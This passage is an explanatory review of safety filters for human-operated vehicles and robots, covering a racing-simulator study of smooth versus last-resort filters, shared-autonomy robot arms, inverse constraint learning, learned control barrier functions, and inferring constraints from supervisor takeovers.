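Everyone drove in three sessions. The first and third lasted five minutes each, without help. In the second, which lasted ten minutes, each group had its assigned filter or none. All participants knew only that an AI might help them, so the researchers could account for the effect of expecting help. When a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change.

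Both filters judged danger with the same learned value function, so differences between them came from how they intervened. Training it took more than three weeks. To find the smooth correction, the program tried 2,000 actions on a line between the driver's command and the action a last-resort filter would take, then picked the one closest to the driver's command that satisfied the rule.

The researchers first searched among all possible actions, but errors in the learned Q led to poor safety results. Restricting the search to a line reduced this problem, although a smaller correction might exist off the line. The proof of the rule also assumes that Q is exact, so it does not guarantee the safety that the filter showed in experiments.

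The smooth filter used γ = 0.7 and ran 30 times a second. By the same calculation as for the car, on a straight approach to a wall it would act only about 0.11 seconds before the last possible moment. The study therefore compared a last-resort filter with a smooth one that also acted fairly late, so its results may not apply to much earlier corrections.

The smooth filter changed the driver's commands more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent), but its average change was smaller (0.184, compared with 0.305). These changes are measured on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake, where the largest possible change is about 3.5. If the averages include moments without a correction, as the researchers' histogram does, a typical correction was about 0.6 with the smooth filter and 1.5 with the last-resort filter.

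The table summarises the main comparisons for the second session:

| Measure | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions with the opponent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
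| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Jerkiness of the car's motion | No significant difference | Significantly less |
| Reported smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Overall satisfaction | Significantly better | Significantly better |

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They had fewer than drivers with the last-resort filter, but the difference could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter is at least as safe. The data are consistent with this but can't rule out a small disadvantage, because each filter group drove for only 290 minutes in the second session and failures were rare.

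The same caution applies to the paper's conclusion that the smooth filter doesn't reduce the operator's *agency*, defined as the driver's degree of control over the vehicle. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, though not significantly higher than drivers with the smooth filter. The evidence that the last-resort filter reduces agency is clearer, since its users felt less in control than they had in their first session.

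Participants who had the last-resort filter also rated it as less predictable than the unassisted group rated the help they thought they might be getting. This result is weak because answers to the two predictability questions were inconsistent. The simulator's seat didn't move, so the smoothness ratings don't reflect how abrupt corrections would feel in a real car.

The collision results are also limited because, during training, the researchers treated the opponent as part of the surroundings and not as someone who might deliberately cause a crash. They argue that planning for a hostile opponent would have made it impossible to race side by side or overtake.

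The safety requirement was also much simpler than many that robots face. The margin g was the smaller of two explicit distances supplied by the simulator, one to the edge of the track and one to the nearest opponent. The program had to learn how the dynamics affected safety, but not what counted as failure. Engineers can apply the same smooth rule to a value learned from camera images, but an error in the learned constraint could then cause a gentle correction that isn't needed or leave a dangerous command unchanged.

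### Signs of over-reliance

If a filter prevents mistakes, the operator may stop learning to avoid them. Oh and colleagues included the third session to look for this. For drivers who never had a filter, the average final lap time fell from session to session. Both filter groups were faster in the second session but slowed down in the third, when they lost the filter, and ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group.

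The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only a hint of over-reliance. The filter may have done some of the work through which drivers learn where to brake, or drivers may have needed time to readjust to a car that responded differently. A longer third session could help distinguish these explanations, because trouble readjusting should fade quickly.

Lap time is also an indirect measure of dependence. A driver who loses a filter might slow down out of caution, which would be a good response. It would be more worrying if the driver braked later because the filter had always corrected late braking. In the takeover experiment by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, drivers generally braked later when they shared control with a program, but the experiment didn't test how they drove after the help ended.

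Oh and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an earlier layer of help that advises the driver without touching the controls. The filter would act only if the driver then failed to correct the mistake. Too much advice could also become a nuisance.

### Help that some operators don't want

A robot arm poses a different problem when a program helps the operator to complete the task as well as to avoid accidents. A common method is to blend two target positions for the robot's hand:

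target = (1 − k)·(person's target) + k·(program's target),

where k sets how much influence the program has. The blend can be dangerous even if both targets are safe. If the person steers to the left of a post and the program to the right, the average leads straight into it.

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter after the blending. The filter, BarrierIK, acts when a program converts the robot hand's target position into joint angles. It limits how fast any part of the arm may approach an obstacle and, within that limit, keeps the hand as close to the target as it can.

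BarrierIK was first compared with a program that penalizes closeness to obstacles but can move closer to them to follow the target more accurately. In automatic tests, contacts with BarrierIK were shorter and shallower. The average number of collisions hardly differed, at 16.8 with BarrierIK against 19.3 with the other program in a scene with a shelf, and 2.05 against 1.55 in a scene with moving obstacles. BarrierIK also made the joints move more jerkily in both scenes, so a barrier function doesn't always give smoother motion than the alternatives. BarrierIK didn't prevent every contact, partly because it calculates movements in small steps and satisfies the barrier function's limit only approximately.

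Ten people then used virtual reality to steer a simulated arm, picking up three cubes and placing them in a basket among obstacles. They used three settings (no obstacle avoidance, the cost-based method and BarrierIK), each with and without the program's help in choosing the target. A trial failed if it ran past three minutes or the arm collided more often than permitted.

When participants ranked the six versions, one group preferred BarrierIK with the program's help and another preferred no assistance. BarrierIK with the program's help had the highest average score on a combined measure of workload, control, assistance and safety, followed by the version without assistance. With only ten participants, no two versions differed significantly on this measure.

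Without BarrierIK, collisions tended to be more frequent when the program helped choose the target. Adding BarrierIK reduced them, but they were fewest when people used BarrierIK and chose the target themselves. This suggests that some operators may benefit from a safety filter without wanting help with the task. If the two are offered only together, these operators could reject the protection along with the guidance.

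Participants' preference for no assistance doesn't show that safety filters are unnecessary. A collision in virtual reality can spoil a trial but can't injure anyone, so participants had less reason to accept interference than someone operating a real arm near a person. Guler and colleagues also used the same settings for everyone, and some participants who disliked the assistance might have accepted a filter that acted later or more gently.

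### Early small corrections or rare large ones

In the racing results, which filter interfered less depends on how one measures interference. The last-resort filter intervened less often, but the smooth filter changed commands less on average, and drivers liked it more and felt more in control with it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend considering the size and timing of interventions as well as their number.

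The consequences of a needless intervention also matter. Auto GCAS must very rarely trigger a recovery by mistake, because pilots may respond by turning it off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where engineers can accept many more false alarms because reopening the doors unnecessarily takes only a few seconds, while failing to detect a person could injure someone. By the same reasoning, a filter that makes only slight corrections can start earlier.

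Starting early also leaves more room for errors in the model. Suppose the driver never brakes, and both filters assume that full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, when it actually slows it by only 3. The last-resort filter starts braking 10 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at more than 6 metres per second. A smooth filter with γ = 0.9 and ten checks per second starts at 20 metres, but brakes so gently at first that the car still hits the wall at just under 3 metres per second. To stop in time, the filter would need a value function that allowed for weak brakes.

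An advantage of large interventions is that they are obvious. A pilot who regains consciousness in a 5 g pull-up knows something went wrong, and investigators can look for the cause. Slight corrections are easier to miss, so a driver may receive hundreds of them and still think they are driving well. The racing study used arrows to make the help visible, but it had no group without arrows, so it can't show whether they worked.

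A last-resort filter seems better suited to an expert who deliberately works close to the limit, if the model is accurate and the recovery is quick. Auto GCAS meets these conditions unusually well, because the F-16 can pull up hard and the terrain doesn't move. A smooth filter seems better suited to less skilled operators, or to situations where an abrupt change of control could itself cause an accident. No experiment has compared both filters across these conditions, so this is a judgement about design and not an established result.

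Operators could also choose the setting themselves, as F-16 pilots do when they select smaller buffers for low flying. Changing γ would make a smooth filter act earlier or later without moving the edge of the safe set. Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, then tested ten values with an automated driver in place of a person. Higher values made the car's motion smoother but changed more of the driver's command. The best combined score came at 0.7, but two of its three equally weighted parts measured comfort and only one measured agency. A driver who cared more about control might reasonably choose a lower value.

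## What does a robot learn when it infers a constraint from safe demonstrations?

The filters in the racing study used an explicit failure set. When nobody has written the constraint down, *inverse constraint learning* can infer it from demonstrations by someone who obeys it. This method assumes that the robot already knows the demonstrator's goal, usually as a *reward*, a number that the demonstrator tries to maximize.

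Suppose a driver wants to cross a yard as quickly as possible. The straight line takes 20 seconds, but the driver takes a 30-second route around the edge. If saving time was the only goal, something on the straight line must be off limits. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) say more generally that an action is likely to be forbidden if the best policy for the goal would take it but the expert doesn't.

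*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a driver might detour along the edge of a yard because the middle is off limits or because they like the view. Researchers therefore generally treat the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

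### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Even when the robot knows the goal, the detour shows only that at least one place on the straight line is forbidden, not which one. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts the remaining possibilities in a small example. A demonstrator takes the shortest permitted path across a grid of 25 squares, some of which form a forbidden U shape. Before the demonstration, each square could be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible constraints.

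Every square on a demonstrated path must be allowed. In addition, every shorter path between the same two squares must contain a forbidden one, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The table gives the number of constraints that still fit:

| Demonstrations | Using only the squares visited | Also using the shorter paths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
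| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations of this kind can't show which of the last three is right, because the three differ only in two squares, and every shorter path that passes through one of these squares also passes through the other.

The program tests whether a square is certainly forbidden by assuming that it is allowed and checking whether any constraint still fits the data. If none does, the square must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that this works only near the edge of a forbidden region, no deeper than the robot can move in one time step. A shortcut through the middle also crosses the outer part, so the robot can't tell whether the middle is forbidden as well. What the robot learns also depends on the demonstrator's goal. When the demonstrator minimises distance and drives in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so the robot learns only that the line is allowed.

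### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how well they predict the demonstrations. They assume a noisily rational demonstrator, so the probability of an allowed route ξ with reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all allowed routes. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z smaller and the demonstrations more probable.

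Suppose three routes across the yard have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the driver always takes the one worth 0. Without a constraint, the probability of that choice is 9 per cent. It rises to 12 per cent if the route worth 1 is forbidden, and to 27 per cent if the route worth 2 is forbidden instead. Avoiding a route is therefore stronger evidence that it is forbidden when its reward is higher.

Forbidding both routes raises the probability to 100 per cent. This is a weakness of the method, because the best-fitting constraint always forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit only slightly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set.

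Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from walks without the obstacle. The method correctly placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three squares outside it. It also can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates.

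### A game over several tasks

Kim and colleagues replaced the list of squares with a neural network, which can handle continuous positions and speeds. They treat learning as a two-player game. One player trains policies to maximize reward under the current constraint, and the other chooses a constraint that separates those policies from the experts.

Let π_k be the trained policy for task k, E_k the expert's policy for the same task, and J(π, c) the average total cost that a policy π runs up when the function c sets the cost of each state and action. The game then proceeds as follows:

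1. The program starts with some cost function c.
2. For each task, it trains the policy π_k that earns the most reward while keeping J(π_k, c) within a limit.
3. It looks for a new c that makes the trained policies as costly as possible compared with the experts, which means maximising the sum of J(π_k, c) − J(E_k, c) over all tasks and over the policies from earlier rounds.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new c. After the last round, it keeps the version that does best on demonstrations it has set aside.

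With only one task, step 3 tends to forbid too much. A trained policy usually keeps some randomness, so it occasionally visits every place it can reach. The program can then widen the gap by forbidding every place where the expert didn't go. A driver who delivers to ten different doors crosses much more of the yard, which prevents the program from forbidding those parts. This works only if the dynamics and the constraint are the same for all ten deliveries.

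Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their results also failed, but one network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

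Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided that the constraint limits the reward each expert can get. For a 25-square grid with eight possible moves, that is 200 policies. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal, so they prove instead that a policy trained with the learned constraint is about as safe as the expert and gets at least as much reward. Both results hold approximately and on average for new tasks from the same distribution, if there were enough training tasks. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee for new tasks is an average, the policy could still be dangerous on a particular one.

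Another test added random noise to the experts' actions. The learned constraint no longer matched the true one, but the trained policy was as safe as the noisy expert and received more reward. A robot can therefore learn safe behaviour for a task from a constraint that is partly wrong.

### Why the result is the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues argue that when the method works perfectly, the constraint it learns represents the unsafe set, not the failure set. They start from their lemma that the best policies are the same whichever set they must avoid. A driver who thinks "don't hit the wall" therefore drives the same way as one who thinks "don't go where I can't stop", so no one can tell from safe demonstrations alone which of these the driver had in mind.

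The theorem concerns an expert who maximises reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how random the actions are. Such an expert prefers profitable actions but occasionally takes every other permitted one. The learner maximises the same sum and starts without any constraint. The proof compares how often they visit each state x, written ρ_L(x) for the learner and ρ_E(x) for the expert:

1. The program trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score c(x) = log(ρ_L(x) / ρ_E(x)).
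2. The learner has no constraint and acts partly at random, so ρ_L(x) is positive everywhere.
3. The expert never enters the unsafe set, because failure would follow. There ρ_E(x) is zero and the score is infinite.
4. The expert visits every other state at least occasionally, so the score there is finite.

The states with an infinite score are exactly the unsafe set, and the program finds them in one round. For the car with strong brakes, this set includes travelling at 10 metres per second when 8 metres from the wall, because no safe demonstration can contain that state.

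Scobee and Sastry's method already contained part of this idea. It forbids any state that has no permitted action, then any action certain to lead to that state, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. When each action has only one possible result, this procedure extends a failure set to the whole unsafe set.

The theorem assumes a perfect solver, a classifier that can represent any function, and an expert who behaves exactly as described. The proof also assumes that failure is certain from every state in the unsafe set, which isn't always true when the dynamics are uncertain. For example, if brake strength is uncertain, a driver whose brakes happen to be strong can pass through part of the worst-case unsafe set and still stop safely, and the program would learn that those states are allowed. The theorem holds only if the expert prepares for the worst case even when it doesn't occur.

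Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars avoiding a round obstacle of radius 1. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default and had the same limits on how fast they could turn. The agile car's controller could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the other car's controller by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to escape the strongest push, but the other could reverse at only 0.1.

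The researchers trained expert programs for about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, then ran Kim and colleagues' method on the demonstrations. The learned constraints resembled the true unsafe sets, which the researchers calculated on a grid of eight million points, and the less agile car had the larger unsafe set. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts had rarely visited. They suggest that the difference between the unsafe and failure sets had attracted little attention because researchers often test these methods on agile robots, for which the unsafe set is hardly larger.

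### Experts who visit only part of the safe set

Human experts don't visit every safe state. A driver who always starts braking 30 metres from the wall will never be 15 metres away at 10 metres per second, although strong brakes make that state safe. The classifier can use only the differences between where the learner goes and where the expert goes:

| | The expert goes there | The expert never goes there |
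|---|---|---|
| **The learner goes there** | Allowed | Forbidden, whether or not it is dangerous |
| **The learner never goes there** | Allowed | No evidence |

With a perfect classifier, part of the theorem still holds. Among the states that the learner visits, the learned constraint forbids every unsafe one, but it also forbids every safe one that the expert never visited. Its boundary could therefore reflect the wall, the brakes, the driver's caution or the lack of a reason to go closer. A safety filter based on this constraint would tend to intervene too early. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this problem because the theorem then requires only that the experts together cover the safe set.

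Yang and Sibai saw this effect in a simulation where the experts stayed fairly close to an obstacle while driving around it. Their classifier correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but also marked open space further away.

States that neither the expert nor the learner visits can cause the opposite error. A neural network scores these states only by extrapolating from others. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the method failed to identify a forbidden diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, and nobody would have made it even if it were allowed. The omission was harmless for that task, but a robot with a different goal might have a reason to make the move.

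*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that estimates how safe each state is and learns a policy directly, including for states outside the demonstrations. It does not recover the constraint, so an engineer gets a policy but no separate constraint to inspect or reuse.

### Learning without dangerous practice

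In step 2 of the game, the program trains policies before it knows the true constraint, so some of them will violate it. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace this practice with predictions:

1. The program learns an approximate model of the dynamics from the demonstrations.
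2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly at random and predicts the result.
3. It estimates the reward for the altered stretch, including what the robot could still earn afterwards, and compares this with the estimate for the expert's own actions.
4. If the altered stretch would have earned more, the program trains a neural network to score it as forbidden.

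Zhang and colleagues prove that such a stretch must violate the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact. Otherwise, the expert would have done the same and received more reward. The program also learns from the demonstrations themselves. If a tiny change in action would have increased the reward, an optimal expert was probably already at the edge of the constraint.

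In its ideal form, this method provides evidence about the failure set itself. An altered stretch that ends in the unsafe set has no safe continuation, so the proof assigns it a value of minus infinity and the program would discard it. The stretches it keeps have already broken the constraint. In practice, the program only estimates future rewards, and it raises the average score of the whole stretch. It can therefore also forbid states just before a violation.

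In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.43 even though it also had data from possibly unsafe policies. A planner that used the learned constraints to steer through the mazes violated the true ones in 4 to 9 per cent of time steps, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. On five more complex tasks, mostly with simulated walking robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent.

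These are large improvements, but a robot that hits an obstacle in 4 per cent of time steps isn't safe. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method needs a known reward, and that the stretches it alters are only as good as the learned dynamics model is away from the demonstrations.

### Moving a learned constraint to another machine

Suppose a program learns perfectly from a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The learned constraint is

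d ≥ v²/10,

which allows 10 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall. Engineers then install it in a car that brakes at only 3 metres per second squared and needs 16.7 metres to stop. If the filter waits until the car reaches the edge of the learned constraint, the car hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. The constraint was correct for the first car, but it permits a crash in the second.

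The engineers can fix this by treating the learned unsafe set as a new failure set and calculating from which states the second car can't avoid it. When the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, each metre it travels reduces d, the distance to the wall, by 1 metre but reduces v²/10 by only 0.6 metres. The margin d − v²/10 therefore shrinks until the car stops, so the car avoids the learned set only if it stops before the wall. The recalculation gives the correct distance, 16.7 metres.

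Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer in this form, with a policy optimised for the new robot, and expect the policy to be too cautious when the constraint comes from a moderately agile robot and the new one is less agile. But the constraint doesn't add any extra caution if the new robot can't do anything that the old one couldn't. From any state where the new robot can stay safe, it can do so along a path that the old robot could also have followed. That path never enters the old robot's unsafe set, so the learned constraint doesn't block it.

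Transfer in the other direction causes excessive caution. A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes keeps the car with stronger brakes 16.7 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, although it could stop within 10 metres. Recalculating for the stronger brakes doesn't remove the excess, because the learned constraint doesn't record how much of the distance was needed for braking. Qadri and colleagues add that the new machine may have no policy that satisfies the transferred constraint.

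They suggest, but have not tested, learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. With cars that brake at 3, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, this would give d ≥ v²/16, or 6.25 metres at 10 metres per second. The result is closer to the wall's true position but still depends on the best brakes in the group.

They also suggest learning the constraint from measurements that don't depend on the dynamics. A classifier that receives only the distance d can't represent a braking distance. If the driver sometimes parks right next to the wall, the classifier would learn that every positive distance is allowed, and so recover the original failure set. Kim and colleagues similarly recovered a speed limit and a position limit by letting the constraint depend only on speed or only on position. However, this approach requires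 engineers to know which measurements define the failure, and they may not know this when the constraint is implicit.

Research on reward learning supports the case for using several machines. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods on sets of dynamics that ranged from equivalent to very different. All methods performed similarly when the dynamics were equivalent, but methods that learned from only one of the dynamics in a set increasingly stalled as the set became more diverse.

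A robot may also have to apply a constraint in new surroundings. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns temporal logic rules from demonstrations. In new test environments, its policies had an average violation rate of 7.8 per cent and earned 86 per cent of the expert's reward. The learned formulas often differed in form from the true ones but led to similar behaviour.

### From demonstrations to a barrier function

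A learned constraint classifies states, but a safety filter also has to find an action that keeps the robot safe. Yang and Sibai therefore use the constraint to train a control barrier function. Their method relies on Qadri and colleagues' result that the learned constraint excludes both failure states and states from which no action can prevent failure. If it excluded only the failure states, it would label the others as safe, and no valid barrier function could include them in its safe set.

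Their method requires the dynamics, safe demonstrations and a *reference controller*, which pursues the goal without regard to safety and takes the place of the known reward. It works as follows:

1. The program simulates the reference controller with a filter that blocks actions leading to states the classifier considers unsafe. At first, the classifier marks nothing as unsafe.
2. It trains the classifier to give high scores to the simulated states and low scores to the expert's.
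3. It repeats these two steps several times.
4. It runs the reference controller without a filter, which produces both safe and unsafe states, and labels them with the classifier.
5. It trains a neural network to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and not to fall too quickly when the robot moves from one safe state to another.

Yang and Sibai compared the result with two other ways of learning from demonstrations. ROCBF labels the states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. iDBF does the same with states that result from actions the expert would be unlikely to take. They also trained a barrier function on the true labels, to find out how much the classifier's errors mattered. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and, after the slash, the percentage that reached the goal:

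| Simulated system | ROCBF | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity directly | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

iDBF had collision rates of 2.8 per cent with the pendulum and 65.7 per cent with the quadrotor, so the new method did better than both alternatives. It nearly matched the true labels on the three simpler systems. With the quadrotor, whose state has six variables, it crashed in about one run in six. Since true labels reduced this to 1.5 per cent, most of the crashes seem to come from errors in the learned constraint and not from the barrier function's training.

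Part of the problem arose because the program saved time in step 1 by searching a grid of possible actions instead of retraining the barrier function in every round. Without this shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent, and training took about a quarter longer. The results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe. All the experts were programs with their own barrier functions, so the tests don't show how well the method handles human habits.

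### What a proof of safety requires

Robey, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function h directly from the expert's states and actions, without first inferring a constraint. ROCBF is a later version of this approach. The program draws a small ball around every demonstrated state and treats a thin layer around all the balls as unsafe. It then looks for a smooth function h that satisfies three conditions:

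- h is clearly positive at the expert's states, except for those too close to the layer.
- h is clearly negative at sample points in the layer.
- At each of the expert's states, the expert's own action keeps h from falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

These conditions apply only at the sampled points, so Robey and colleagues limit the steepness of h to cover the points in between. Suppose h is at most −0.3 at every sample, and no point in the layer is more than 0.033 from a sample. If h changes by less than 9 per unit of distance, it can't rise to zero between samples, so it is negative throughout the layer. The same reasoning extends the other conditions from the samples to their surroundings. Robey and colleagues prove that a function that passes all these checks is a valid barrier function in the region around the demonstrations.

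The proof requires known dynamics, dense samples, and reliable limits on how quickly h and its rate of change can vary. The balls around the expert's states must also be safe, so the expert can't pass too close to a failure. Density is the hardest requirement to meet, because the number of samples needed grows with the number of variables as steeply as the number of grid points in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Demonstrations can reduce this number by concentrating the samples on states that matter for the task.

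Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions for a system with two variables. They then applied the method to two simulated aircraft with six variables in total, using demonstrations from a program in one test and from people playing a web-based simulation in the other. For every starting position tested, both learned functions kept the aircraft apart. This is encouraging evidence that human demonstrations can work, but they didn't report the full verification for the aircraft. They also added sampled safe and unsafe states to the training data, and they already knew the safety rule, a minimum distance between the aircraft.

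The direct method doesn't require the expert's goal, because it doesn't take into account what the expert gave up. As a result, it can't distinguish a dangerous state from one the expert had no reason to visit. This may explain why, in Yang and Sibai's simplest test, ROCBF prevented every collision but let the robot reach its goal in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. Their own method uses the reference controller to identify states the expert avoided despite having a reason to go there, but it has no comparable proof.

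*CPED-NCBFs* (2025) aims for a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty. It uses conformal prediction to check a barrier function learned from demonstrations. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses errors on a separate set of examples to bound the errors on new ones. The bound normally requires both sets of examples to come from the same distribution, which may no longer be true if the robot moves to a different building or its brakes weaken.

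## What do takeovers and corrections reveal about the constraint?

A takeover seems to add information to an uninterrupted demonstration because it singles out a particular state, such as the point 25 metres from a wall where a supervisor grabs the wheel. A driver who keeps well clear of the wall doesn't show where the danger begins. But a successful takeover also prevents us from observing whether there would have been a failure without it.

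### Several explanations for one takeover

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, full braking slows it by 5 metres per second each second, and the supervisor takes over 25 metres from the wall. The car needs only 10 metres to stop. The supervisor may have acted 15 metres early for any of these reasons:

- They allow 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car covers 15 metres.
- They prefer gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, which takes 10²/(2·2) = 25 metres.
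- They want the car to stop 15 metres short of the wall.
- They distrust the robot and take over whenever a wall is 25 metres away.

The explanations make different predictions at other speeds:

| Explanation | Takeover at 5 m/s | Takeover at 10 m/s | Takeover at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows 1.5 s to react | 10 m | 25 m | 70 m |
| Prefers gentle braking | 6.25 m | 25 m | 100 m |
| Wants to stop 15 m short | 17.5 m | 25 m | 55 m |
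| Distrusts the robot near walls | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |

A robot that has only recorded takeovers at 10 metres per second can't choose between the two explanations, no matter how many takeovers it has recorded. A few takeovers at 20 metres per second would help a great deal. At that speed, a half-second variation in a person's timing changes the position by 10 metres, which is small compared with the 30-metre difference between 70 and 100 metres.

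Varying the speed doesn't separate every pair of explanations. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared takes over at the same points as one who prefers gentle braking. But after taking over, the first presses the brake pedal to the floor and stops 15 metres short of the wall, while the second presses it less than halfway and uses the whole distance. The robot therefore needs to record what the supervisor does after taking control, as well as when they take it.

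Reaction time also shifts the recorded position. If a supervisor becomes alarmed at 40 metres and needs 1.5 seconds to take hold of the wheel, the log may show the takeover at 25 metres, 15 metres after the state that prompted it.

### Fitting the supervisor's own safe set

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the supervisor as a last-resort filter with possibly mistaken beliefs. The supervisor has some idea of how the robot moves, and this implies a personal safety value function V_S. In the model, they take over when

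V_S(x) = μ + noise,

where μ is an extra margin and the noise covers errors of perception and variations in reaction time. A program estimates all of this from recorded takeovers:

1. It calculates a value function for each of several candidate dynamics.
2. It evaluates each function at the states where the person took over.
3. For each candidate, it uses the average of these values as μ and their spread as the size of the noise.
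4. It chooses the candidate that makes the takeovers most probable, which is the one with the smallest spread.

For the car, the candidates could be different values of the braking strength b, with V = d − v²/(2b). Suppose the supervisor takes over once at d = 25 metres and v = 10 metres per second, and again at d = 100 metres and v = 20 metres per second. With b = 5, V is 15 metres at the first takeover and 60 at the second, but with b = 2 it is zero at both. The program would infer that the supervisor expects braking of 2 metres per second squared and adds no margin.

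The inferred constraint can be wrong even when the model fits the takeovers exactly. The supervisor who allows 1.5 seconds to react takes over at 25 and 70 metres. The model has no term for a constant reaction time, but it fits both takeovers exactly with b = 3.33 and a margin of 10 metres. A takeover at a third speed would reveal the mistake. At 30 metres per second, for example, the fitted model predicts a takeover at 145 metres, but this supervisor would take over at 135.

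McPherson and colleagues tested their method on 12 people. The participants first steered a simulated vehicle for a minute to learn how it moved, then watched it drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. In 397 of 440 interventions, the vehicle was still in the true safe set, meaning it could have avoided the obstacle. The researchers excluded anyone whose fitted boundary was less conservative than the true one, so this figure may overstate how cautious people are. But it suggests that a robot that treats every takeover as the edge of the unsafe set will usually place that edge too far from the obstacle.

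The participants then supervised teams of robots that failed to detect an obstacle one time in five. A participant could remove an obstacle to prevent a crash, but lost points for doing so. When the robots turned away from detected obstacles only at the edge of the true safe set, participants removed an average of 12.54 of these obstacles per trial. When the robots turned at the boundary fitted to the participant, the average was 7.31. When the robots doubled the assumed size of every obstacle, with nothing fitted to the participant, the average was 4.68, which was not significantly different from 7.31. The fitted boundary therefore described the participants fairly well, but the experiment didn't show that robots need a personal boundary instead of general caution.

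The obstacles' positions were known throughout, so the program only had to learn how each person judged the robot. When the constraint is unknown too, the program has to infer both the constraint and the person's judgment of the robot from the takeovers.

### What would have happened otherwise

Simulation can estimate the missing outcome. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, simulates what a car would have done if its trained operator had not taken over. The simulation uses the recorded behaviour of the car and other road users up to the takeover and predicts only the next few seconds. Waymo uses individual results to find and fix software faults, and combined results to measure how well its cars perform on the road.

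These simulations can be much more realistic than invented scenarios because they start from real events. The results still depend on the models, and Waymo warns that future models may give different outcomes. A simulation also needs a definition of failure. It can show that the car would have hit the wall, but not that the passenger would have found the stop uncomfortably close.

A slow robot can ask the person directly. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) describes a program that halts a robot arm when it predicts a failure and asks the person whether the arm would have failed. The answer provides the missing label, even for an unwritten rule, although it is still the person's prediction.

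### Blocking actions before they happen

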